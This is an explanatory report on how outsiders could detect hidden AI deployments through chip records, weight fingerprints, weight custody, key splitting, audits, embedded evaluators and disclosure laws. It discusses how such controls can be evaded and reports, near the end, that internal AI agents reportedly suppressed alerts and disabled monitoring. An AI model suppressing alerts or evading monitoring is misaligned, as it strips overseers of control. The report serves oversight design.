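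Sales records can easily become wrong after the first sale if chips are smuggled. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that it said had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Prosecutors said the network used false paperwork to conceal what the goods were and where they were going. Even if the original sales were genuine, the seller's records no longer showed who had the chips.

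These were attempts to smuggle chips across borders into countries where American law restricts their sale. A developer hiding a side cluster at home would avoid customs checks. But a well-known developer has employees, auditors and assets at risk, which a small trading company may not. The smuggling is therefore good evidence that registers need to follow resales, but weak evidence of how often a major developer would exploit the gap.

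### American rules on cloud customers

The United States has tried to make cloud providers identify some of their customers. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require providers to check the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An order from January 2021 that also called for identity checks remained in effect, but it too relied on the department to write binding rules.

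Remote access is a related gap in export controls. American law restricts shipments of advanced chips to China, but it has generally not treated renting the same chips over the internet as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such access. The House passed it in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

Both measures concern foreign users. Heim and colleagues proposed extending identity checks to American customers that use computing at the scale frontier models need, so that the government could see domestic risks. Without that extension, an American developer could rent an undeclared cluster from an American provider under its own name, and neither measure would require the provider to report the rental.

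## Tracking copies of a model

A rented cluster becomes a shadow deployment only when someone loads a model onto it. Sales records and cloud bills can reveal the chips, but not which model ran on them or how many copies of it exist, because nobody has to buy or deliver a copied file.

The size of that file is easy to estimate:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight Nvidia H200s has 8 × 141 GB, or 1,128 GB, of chip memory, so the whole model fits in one server with 128 GB left for users' requests. If the example company's 1,000 hidden chips were H200s, they would fill 125 such servers, and one copied file, which would fit on a portable drive, could supply the model to all of them.

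When someone takes a chip from a warehouse, the warehouse has one chip fewer, and an inspector can notice the gap. Copying a model leaves the original exactly as it was. A verifier could try to keep a balance anyway:

copies in existence = copies made − copies deleted

But both numbers on the right come from the company's own records, and no supplier has separate records to check them against. Even an honest company can't prove that it deleted its last copy of a model, because it would have to show that no other copy exists anywhere.

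### What a list of models must contain

A verifier has to start from the company's own list, which needs a separate entry for each version of a model. A list of product names would help little, because one product may run on several versions and the most worrying versions may never become products.

| Information in the entry | What a verifier could do with it |
|---|---|
| Version, date and parent model | Look for gaps in a series, and ask what changed between versions |
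| Safeguards, including whether the version is helpful-only | Decide which versions need the strictest control |
| Hash of the weights | Check that a file really is the listed version |
| Location of every copy, including backups and copies at cloud providers | Inspect those places, and ask about copies found elsewhere |
| People and programs allowed to run it | Compare them with the access log |

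The entries should cover small files too. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and save the changes in a separate file, often less than a hundredth of the size. The original's hash stays the same, but the model behaves differently when someone loads both files together.

A complete list of copies would grow quickly. Forethought notes that technical staff often fine-tune models in their research, and that any such run could produce a version that breaks the original's rules. If 200 researchers each saved five altered versions a week, the company would add 52,000 entries a year. Software would have to create most of the entries, and the verifier would have to decide which to examine more closely.

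Nobody enforces record-keeping for public models, and more than 60% of those on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A developer has better reasons than a hobbyist to track its models, but its researchers may be just as careless about recording their experiments.

### Recognising an exact copy

The simplest way to identify a model is to compute a hash of its whole file. The calculation uses every byte, so changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different hash.

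Hashes are useful for checking that a known model has not changed. Forethought recommends taking one immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and regularly comparing it with the hash of the model in use. This would reveal a secret loyalty that someone added later, but not one already present when training ended. Hashes could also help an outside tester confirm that the company deployed the model it submitted for testing.

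Hashes are much less useful for finding hidden copies. Companies routinely round a model's weights to save memory, which creates a working copy with a new hash. A verifier who searched a company's storage for known hashes would find only exact copies.

A verifier could search more strictly by looking for every file large enough to be a model and asking the company about any whose hash is not on the list. But an encrypted model looks like any other encrypted file, and the company decides which disks the verifier can search.

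### Fingerprints that survive further training

Researchers have developed fingerprints that change much less than a hash when someone alters a model. These fingerprints work because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how closely the samples match. For one seven-billion-parameter model, a compressed copy scored 0.998 against the original, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

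Other methods compare different features. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measure the overall size of the weights in each layer and compare how it changes from layer to layer. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of activity inside a model when it refuses a request. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) instead describes a way to implant an identifying mark.

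| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 altered models, 8 possible parents | Right parent for all 13; no false match in 107 comparisons of unrelated models |
| Chen and colleagues | More than 110 pairs of models | Perfect separation between models with the same base and models that only belong to the same series |
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | 76 altered models from 6 families | Right family for all 76 |
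| *Prompt2Fingerprint* | 10 marked versions of each model, after further training | Nearly all marks survived in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, slightly fewer in one with 0.5 billion |

A tool can get a perfect score on a small test and still be prone to errors. A tool that recognised only 79% of parents would still get 13 out of 13 about one time in 20. A tool with a false-positive rate of 2.8% would have the same chance of making no mistakes in 107 independent comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir say that their result means only "no errors at this scale". Outside the scored test, their tool found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 to 48 layers.

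A dispute over a Huawei model shows how hard it can be to settle a case with a fingerprint. In July 2025 an anonymous group published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which compares how widely the weights vary in each layer. It found a correlation of 0.927 between the Huawei model and one from Alibaba, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The repository with the analysis went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

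Fingerprints have a more basic limitation inside a single company, where most models descend from a few base models and a verifier would therefore expect a match. A match wouldn't show whether an unlisted version was a harmless experiment or a helpful-only model. A fingerprint based on refusals may be especially unreliable for helpful-only models, because removing safeguards changes how a model refuses.

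The verifier also needs access to a model before it can take a fingerprint. The company has to add implanted marks itself, and it could fail to add them to a secret version. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberate changes to the weights can defeat fingerprints. Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model doesn't inherit any weights.

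### Custody of the weights

Hidden copies are so hard to find that it may be easier to stop people from making them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security, based on interviews with more than 30 experts. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered Level 5 out of reach in 2024.

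At level 2, a company keeps model weights on servers, never on laptops, encrypts them, and stores the keys in a separate system. It either blocks unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. At level 3, it keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, and researchers can't make their own copies.

An encrypted model can't run until a chip receives the key. RAND's Level 4 adds confidential computing, which was not ready for production when RAND wrote its report. Usually, a server sends an attestation of its hardware and software, and the key system compares it with a list of approved machines. If the server is on the list, the key system sends the key directly to the chip's protected memory. A stolen file would be unreadable on any machine not on the list.

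A company sometimes needs another full copy of a model, for example to equip a new data center. RAND would require several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and would allow no more than 20 people to make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to security-critical code.

Researchers also need to run their own programs on the weights. RAND suggests letting them do this in a secure environment that releases very little data, such as 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying the model would take centuries:

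10¹² bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years

RAND advises a wide margin, because a model can still work well at four bits per weight, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. Even a file a tenth of the size would take 28 years. The experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

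A model that serves customers needs a much faster connection. The group of 128 chips in the earlier bandwidth example produces about 0.5 megabytes of text a second. Sending a 1 TB file at that rate would take 23 days, or 28 hours over the group's full 10-megabyte-per-second link. A connection far too slow for training a model across several sites can still be fast enough to copy one. RAND would therefore let customers' connections carry only text and monitor them for unusual traffic.

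Finally, the company records every access to the weights in an append-only log. At level 4, hardware protects this log too.

Companies have adopted some of these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Its security standard for that model did not cover sophisticated insiders. Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the 2024 report on verifying AI agreements, said in an undated talk called *Security* that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but she expected this to become less common.

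### When the chief executive gives the order

RAND designed these controls to stop thieves and disloyal employees. In a shadow deployment, the people who want the secret copy are in charge of the people who operate the controls.

| Control | Effect on a thief or lone employee | If the chief executive orders a secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Can't read the file without the key | Staff who run the key system can release the key |
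| List of approved machines | Can't run the copy elsewhere | Staff can add the hidden servers to the list |
| Approval by two people | Needs an accomplice | Both approvers work for the chief executive, but both now know about the copy |
| Limit on outgoing data | Would need years to copy the model | Staff can raise the limit or make an authorised copy |
| Access log | Leaves a trace | The trace is useful only if an outsider can see the log |

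The controls still have some value, because several people have to take part and any of them might refuse or talk. RAND's level 4 also calls for a security team with the authority to put security ahead of other people's wishes. That would make an improper order harder to carry out, but a chief executive may be able to replace the head of security. If AI systems take over the approvals, making a secret copy may not require any human accomplices.

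Forethought argues that senior executives are the most serious threat and that security must hold even against them. It suggests letting people use models without safeguards only through an interface that records what they do, or with permission from several people. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. Projects that use more compute could need more people to sign off.

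Forethought also recommends having a team test the whole system by trying to get unauthorised access under realistic conditions. For a shadow deployment, a realistic test would give that team an executive's authority to see whether staff would follow an improper order.

A more fundamental option is to avoid training models that lack safeguards. Researchers would lose a useful tool, however, and a company could still create such a model later, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes few resources. Forethought concedes that preventing misuse through fine-tuning needs more research. It expects leaders to find its measures harder to remove once they are well established and reduce productivity only slightly.

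### Giving part of the key to an outsider

A requirement that two people approve would be much stronger if the chief executive could not dismiss one of them. A company could do this by splitting the decryption key with an outside party, such as a regulator or an auditor.

Suppose the key is the three-digit number 482. A secure device gives the company a random number, 915, gives the outsider 567, and erases the key. To recover it, the device adds the two numbers and keeps the last three digits:

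915 + 567 = 1,482 → 482

Someone who holds only one of the numbers learns nothing about the key, because all 1,000 possible keys are still equally likely. Real keys are far longer, and other methods can split a key among three parties so that any two can recover it.

Splitting the key doesn't secure copies made before the weights were encrypted. The company trains the model on its own chips, where the weights are normally readable, so a leader could keep a copy during training. To prevent this, the outsider would have to be involved from the start. The chips would also have to keep the weights in protected memory whenever they used them, or the company could make an unprotected copy the first time it received the key.

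Such a system could cause delays. If the example company had 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and each restarted once a month, the outsider would receive about 17 requests an hour. Software could approve restarts of known servers, leaving people to decide about new machines and new models. But if the outsider's system failed, any server that restarted would stay out of service.

The outsider would also become a target for thieves. A thief who stole its part of the key would then need only the company's part to read the weights. If an attacker destroyed the outsider's part, the company might be unable to use its own model. Backups would reduce that danger but give thieves more copies to steal.

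The most serious drawback is the power this would give the key-holder. A regulator could shut down a company's model by refusing to release its part of the key. Critics raise the same objection to chip licences. Splitting the key among three parties, any two of whom could use it, would remove any single party's veto, but the company would then need to win over only one of the other two.

### Keeping the weights in a monitored data center

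Scher and Thiergart argue that to verify how a company uses a model, an overseer has to know about every running copy and make sure that the required oversight applies to all of them. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in the data center where the company trained the model, or in a few others, and monitor all inference there. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop.

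The security would have to withstand the developer itself, so outsiders would need to help design it and watch it continuously. They could tap the network connections at the site's boundary, but they would also have to search people for storage devices. RAND's level 5 is similarly meant to stop even staff with approved access from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

If the confinement worked, the example company could not run its best model on a side cluster, even if nobody found the cluster. An unregistered workload inside the monitored site would be harder to prevent, because the weights are already there. Scher and Thiergart suggest software that checks the model's inputs and outputs, but admit it may be difficult to verify that this software is running properly.

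They also consider two less restrictive arrangements. A company could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them, but those chips might not be secure enough. More speculatively, one layer of the model could run in a monitored center while the rest ran elsewhere. Every request would then have to pass through that center, unless someone could reproduce the missing layer or the developer had kept a copy of the full weights.

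Another possibility is to restrict which models the world's AI chips can run. Scher and Thiergart think this might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than 64 advanced chips. The 1 TB model in the example needs only eight.

Keeping weights in a few places would be expensive for companies that serve customers around the world. Anthropic rents computing power from many suppliers, and each site that held its weights would need the same protection. The approach also can't recover copies that got out before monitoring began, or control models that a company has released for public download.

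Knowledge can leave the site even if the weights don't. A company could train another model elsewhere on the first model's answers (distillation). Researchers also know how to build models, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge can't be isolated as a single digital object. Researchers can pass on some of it in a brief conversation.

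## Who has the right to look: audits, pledges and disclosure laws

Almost every check described so far needs something the company controls, such as its chips' receipts, the contents of its racks or its list of models. Outsiders with no legal right to these things can only ask for them. Today AI companies mostly choose which auditors and evaluators to let in, and disclosure laws mostly require summaries that the companies write themselves.

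### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Higher-level audits take longer, give the auditor more access and depend on fewer assumptions about the company's honesty. The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could find out about undeclared systems | Rough cost |
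|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Nothing, because the auditor largely takes the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Nothing reliable about undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems | $1 million or more |
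| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs, compute accounting, authority to examine anything | Major undisclosed training runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, inspections at short notice | Even fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs, and systems without safeguards | Several million dollars a year |

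An AAL-2 auditor sees compute allocation records but can't independently verify that they are complete. Brundage and colleagues say auditors at this level assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company.

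An AAL-3 auditor could say that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. That statement would probably not cover the example company's 1,000 hidden chips, which would take eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate deception. It combines hardware attestation with unannounced inspections, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several independently selected audit teams would use different tools and evidence. Employees could earn a reward for reporting unaccounted compute.

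In theory, an AAL-4 audit would find the example company's hidden chips, but nobody has carried one out. Brundage and colleagues call such audits infeasible today and think they might be ready in late 2027 if large investments begin soon. The audits depend on the same unfinished tools as the technical checks. Inspectors would also still need chip sales records to know which buildings to search for a side cluster.

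For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Those audits could expose carelessness, but not a shadow deployment that the company's leaders had worked to hide. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be candidates to carry out such audits, but these contributors do not claim that today's audits can rule out fraud.

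### Internal auditors and the board

Large companies also have internal auditors, who check whether the company's own controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan, the board approves it, and the auditors report directly to the board. In principle they have unrestricted access to the company's information, so they can look more deeply and more often than most outsiders can.

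Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, audits of the technical systems around them and audits of the company's decision-making. Audits of the technical systems would help most with shadow deployments, because they cover logging, the protection of weights and access to unreleased models. For example, an auditor could compare the weight-access log with the list of models, or test whether a senior manager can get logging switched off. Audits of decision-making could examine who has the power to override a safety rule.

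The auditors' direct line to the board matters most when they suspect the chief executive, because without it their report would go to the chief executive. But it helps only if the directors are willing to act on the report. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Jonas Schuett questions how well internal auditors can stay independent in fast-moving, founder-run companies. A board loyal to a founder could also approve an audit plan that leaves out the founder's projects.

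Hiring an outside firm would make the auditors more independent but would expose more secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company, with outside specialists for some tasks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management, but lets them decide who does the auditing.

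American securities law lets external auditors bypass a disloyal or passive board. If an auditor reports a serious illegal act to the board and the company takes no proper action, the board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must inform the commission itself. An AI law could similarly require internal auditors to report undeclared models or clusters to a regulator.

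### The pledges of September 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September 2026 and spoke of "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and to whom they would report.

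The companies then negotiated with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR proposed on 14 October that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose any limits on their access.

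Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks without needing an invitation, whereas METR needed one from Anthropic.

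OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The table shows what the main evaluators at the two companies examine.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
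| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies how models work internally | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

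Several researchers complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

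Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. Under the conditions he quotes, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

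### What the evaluators can learn about hidden systems

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices can hear about projects that never appear in official documents, which makes them more useful against shadow deployments than outsiders who test a model over the internet. But employees have to be willing to talk to them. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the employees' account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

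Access to compute records is less certain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute information as too commercially sensitive to publish and offers evaluators deep access instead. Anthropic's arrangement with METR does not list compute records among the excluded categories, so METR can probably ask for them. OpenAI's examples of what its evaluators may see, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Compute records are not among the examples, but the list is not presented as complete.

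The limited scope of evaluators' assignments is a bigger obstacle. In September, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all of the company's deployments. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo has access only to the models that it and OpenAI have agreed on. Apollo could find that those models behaved well in internal use and still not know whether OpenAI was running others.

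None of these arrangements reaches AAL-3, which would give the auditor authority to examine any system and require someone other than the company to pay for the audit. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Under the accord, a developer could appoint an evaluator that studies only one kind of risk and has no reason to ask how many chips the company owns.

### What the disclosure laws require

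*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and bills from 2025 treat systems that companies use only internally. It describes three gaps: a law may not clearly cover internal use, it may require reports too rarely for systems that change all the time, or the regulator may have no way to learn which systems exist. The table summarises the paper's findings as of January 2026.

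| Law or bill | Coverage of internal use | Updates | Information for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Explicit, but key terms such as "extensively" are undefined | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Explicit, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
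| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | New assessment after a "material" change, as the company judges it | Detailed reports on models placed on the market; mainly a general safety framework for internal systems |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | No enforcement unless the company releases the system | Annual updates to Congress | Code, data and weights on request |

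SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later modifications. An unlisted copy of such a model remains covered after fine-tuning, however few chips the company used to alter it. A large developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. If the developer never assesses a hidden model, it has no assessment of that model to summarise. It may still be violating its published safety framework, which the law requires it to follow, but the state would have to discover the model before it could enforce that requirement.

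The law uses computing power to decide which companies it covers, but it does not require them to list their clusters or explain how they use their chips. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. California protects some employees who report dangers, which could be the most useful provision against a shadow deployment, but New York's law lacks this protection. New York's register makes it easier to identify the developers, but not the systems they run. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

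European law requires more disclosure about computing. Companies must normally notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold the example company's 1,000 hidden chips would take about ten months to reach. Companies must also document the computing used to train a particular model, but this documentation doesn't account for all of their chips.

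Whether the Act covers internal models is also debatable. Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because it refers to systems "put into service" for a company's "own use". However, one of the Act's explanatory recitals says that the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim that its research agents fit that description.

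Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code. These powers help it learn more about models it already knows exist, but Kwon and Casper's circular problem remains for the others, because oversight "requires information that only oversight could compel".

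Requiring companies to report large clusters would have helped to solve that circular problem. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about large AI clusters, including their location and computing power. It also called for identity checks on cloud customers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the cluster reports every quarter, but this rule, like the one on identity checks, was unfinished when the order ended.

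The order's initial threshold was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center. At the H100 speed used earlier, 1,000 chips can do about 10¹⁸ operations per second:

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 10¹⁸

The side cluster would have been 1% of the size that triggered a report, and the example company's entire fleet would have been almost exactly at the threshold. To cover side clusters, a new rule would need a threshold about a hundred times lower, or a duty to report every cluster once a company's total passed a certain size. A company could still leave a cluster out of its report, but doing so would then be illegal in itself.

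### A disputed subpoena in California

Investigators can sometimes demand records under ordinary law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. He sued the company on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law.

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases.

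OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. The case is not about a hidden system, and Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

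The dispute does show how slowly a compulsory request can produce records, even after a public incident with a known date and victim. With a shadow deployment, investigators might have no incident to ask about. They could demand a list of all internal models, but they would still need outside evidence to judge whether the list was complete.

### Penalties and the gain from hiding

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Renting the example company's side cluster costs $1.46 million a month, so the SB 53 maximum for one violation equals about three weeks' rent. Four false quarterly summaries might count as four violations, but the maximum penalty of $4 million would be less than a quarter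 of the annual rent.

The maximum European fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, 3% would be about $1 billion. The fine can apply to incomplete information as well as false information, so it could cover a list that omits one system even if every entry on it is true.

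A company that thinks only about money would hide a system if:

gain from hiding > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose hiding a model lets the example company avoid a delay that would cost it $100 million, which is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in that period. The next table uses the detection rates calculated earlier for compute accounting with different amounts of error.

| Error in the monthly balance | Chance of detecting 1,000 hidden chips | Penalty needed to outweigh the gain |
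|---|---|---|
| 5% of capacity | 7% | $1.4 billion |
| 1% of capacity | 26% | $385 million |
| 0.3% of capacity | 95% | $105 million |

A $1 million penalty is far too small to deter a violation in any row. The European maximum would be enough in the last two rows, but authorities rarely impose it, and an alarm alone would not prove a violation. A company that was exposed could also lose customers and employees, which adds to the deterrent effect of the fine. The table suggests that better measurement and higher penalties can partly substitute for each other.

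Penalties for individuals may work better against a leader who is pursuing power, who may not care about the company's money. Under American law, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can already face up to 20 years in prison. Lawmakers could require a similar personal signature on a company's list of clusters and models. That would also make it harder for the chief executive to claim that an omission was someone else's mistake.

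### Making refusal a violation

If lying carries a penalty but refusing to answer does not, a company with something to hide will refuse. European law penalizes refusal too. For models within its scope, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request for information or withholds access, without first proving that the model broke another rule.

In financial auditing, if managers prevent an auditor from seeing important evidence, the auditor may have to decline to give an opinion, and the Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept annual accounts without one. Apollo's right to report OpenAI's refusals is weaker, because readers learn that information is missing but nobody has to provide it.

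Punishing every unexplained discrepancy is riskier, because at the 5% monthly false alarm rate used earlier, it would penalize nearly half of honest companies each year. A fairer rule would give the company a deadline to explain each alarm. If the explanation failed, the verifier would measure again by another method. The company would be in violation only if it failed to keep or produce the records that could settle the question.

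If the second measurement also had a 5% false alarm rate and its errors were independent, an honest company would fail both in 0.25% of months, or about 3% of years. The errors would often not be independent, since inefficient software can cause false alarms in several methods at once. The company would therefore need a chance to show that its jobs run slowly before any penalty. Tax authorities similarly may deny a deduction for a cost that a business can't document, without having to prove fraud.

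### Cost, secrecy and state power

Companies object that such audits would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the example company's computing costs about $1.75 billion a year, so a $5 million audit would add 0.3%. Staff time and delayed projects might cost more than the auditor's fee. The burden would be heavier for a small developer, which is one reason to apply the strictest duties only to large companies, as SB 53 does with a revenue threshold of $500 million.

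Trade secrecy is a more serious problem. Reuters reports that evaluators and companies have repeatedly clashed over information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property but that can also matter for judging risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises with monitored devices, or dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator and a company protect their secrets from each other, but only on small systems.

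Checking completeness may also require access to fewer secrets than judging a model's safety. An auditor who compares chip counts, hours and hashes doesn't have to learn how a model works. Companies also consider their compute figures sensitive, but the auditor could keep them confidential and publish only whether all the compute is accounted for.

As with chip licences, the hardest objection is that a state could abuse its powers to harass critics or help a favoured company. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under a non-profit body that could revoke their accreditation. This would reduce the government's role but not remove it, since Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need government help with enforcement and access to national security information. Governments may also be too reluctant to look. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI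 executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business owner refuses to let them in. To get one, they don't have to show that a crime is likely, and a neutral inspection plan can be enough. A law on AI inspections could follow the same procedure. A company could refuse the first request without penalty and make its case to a judge. It would break the law only if it still kept inspectors out after the judge ruled against it.
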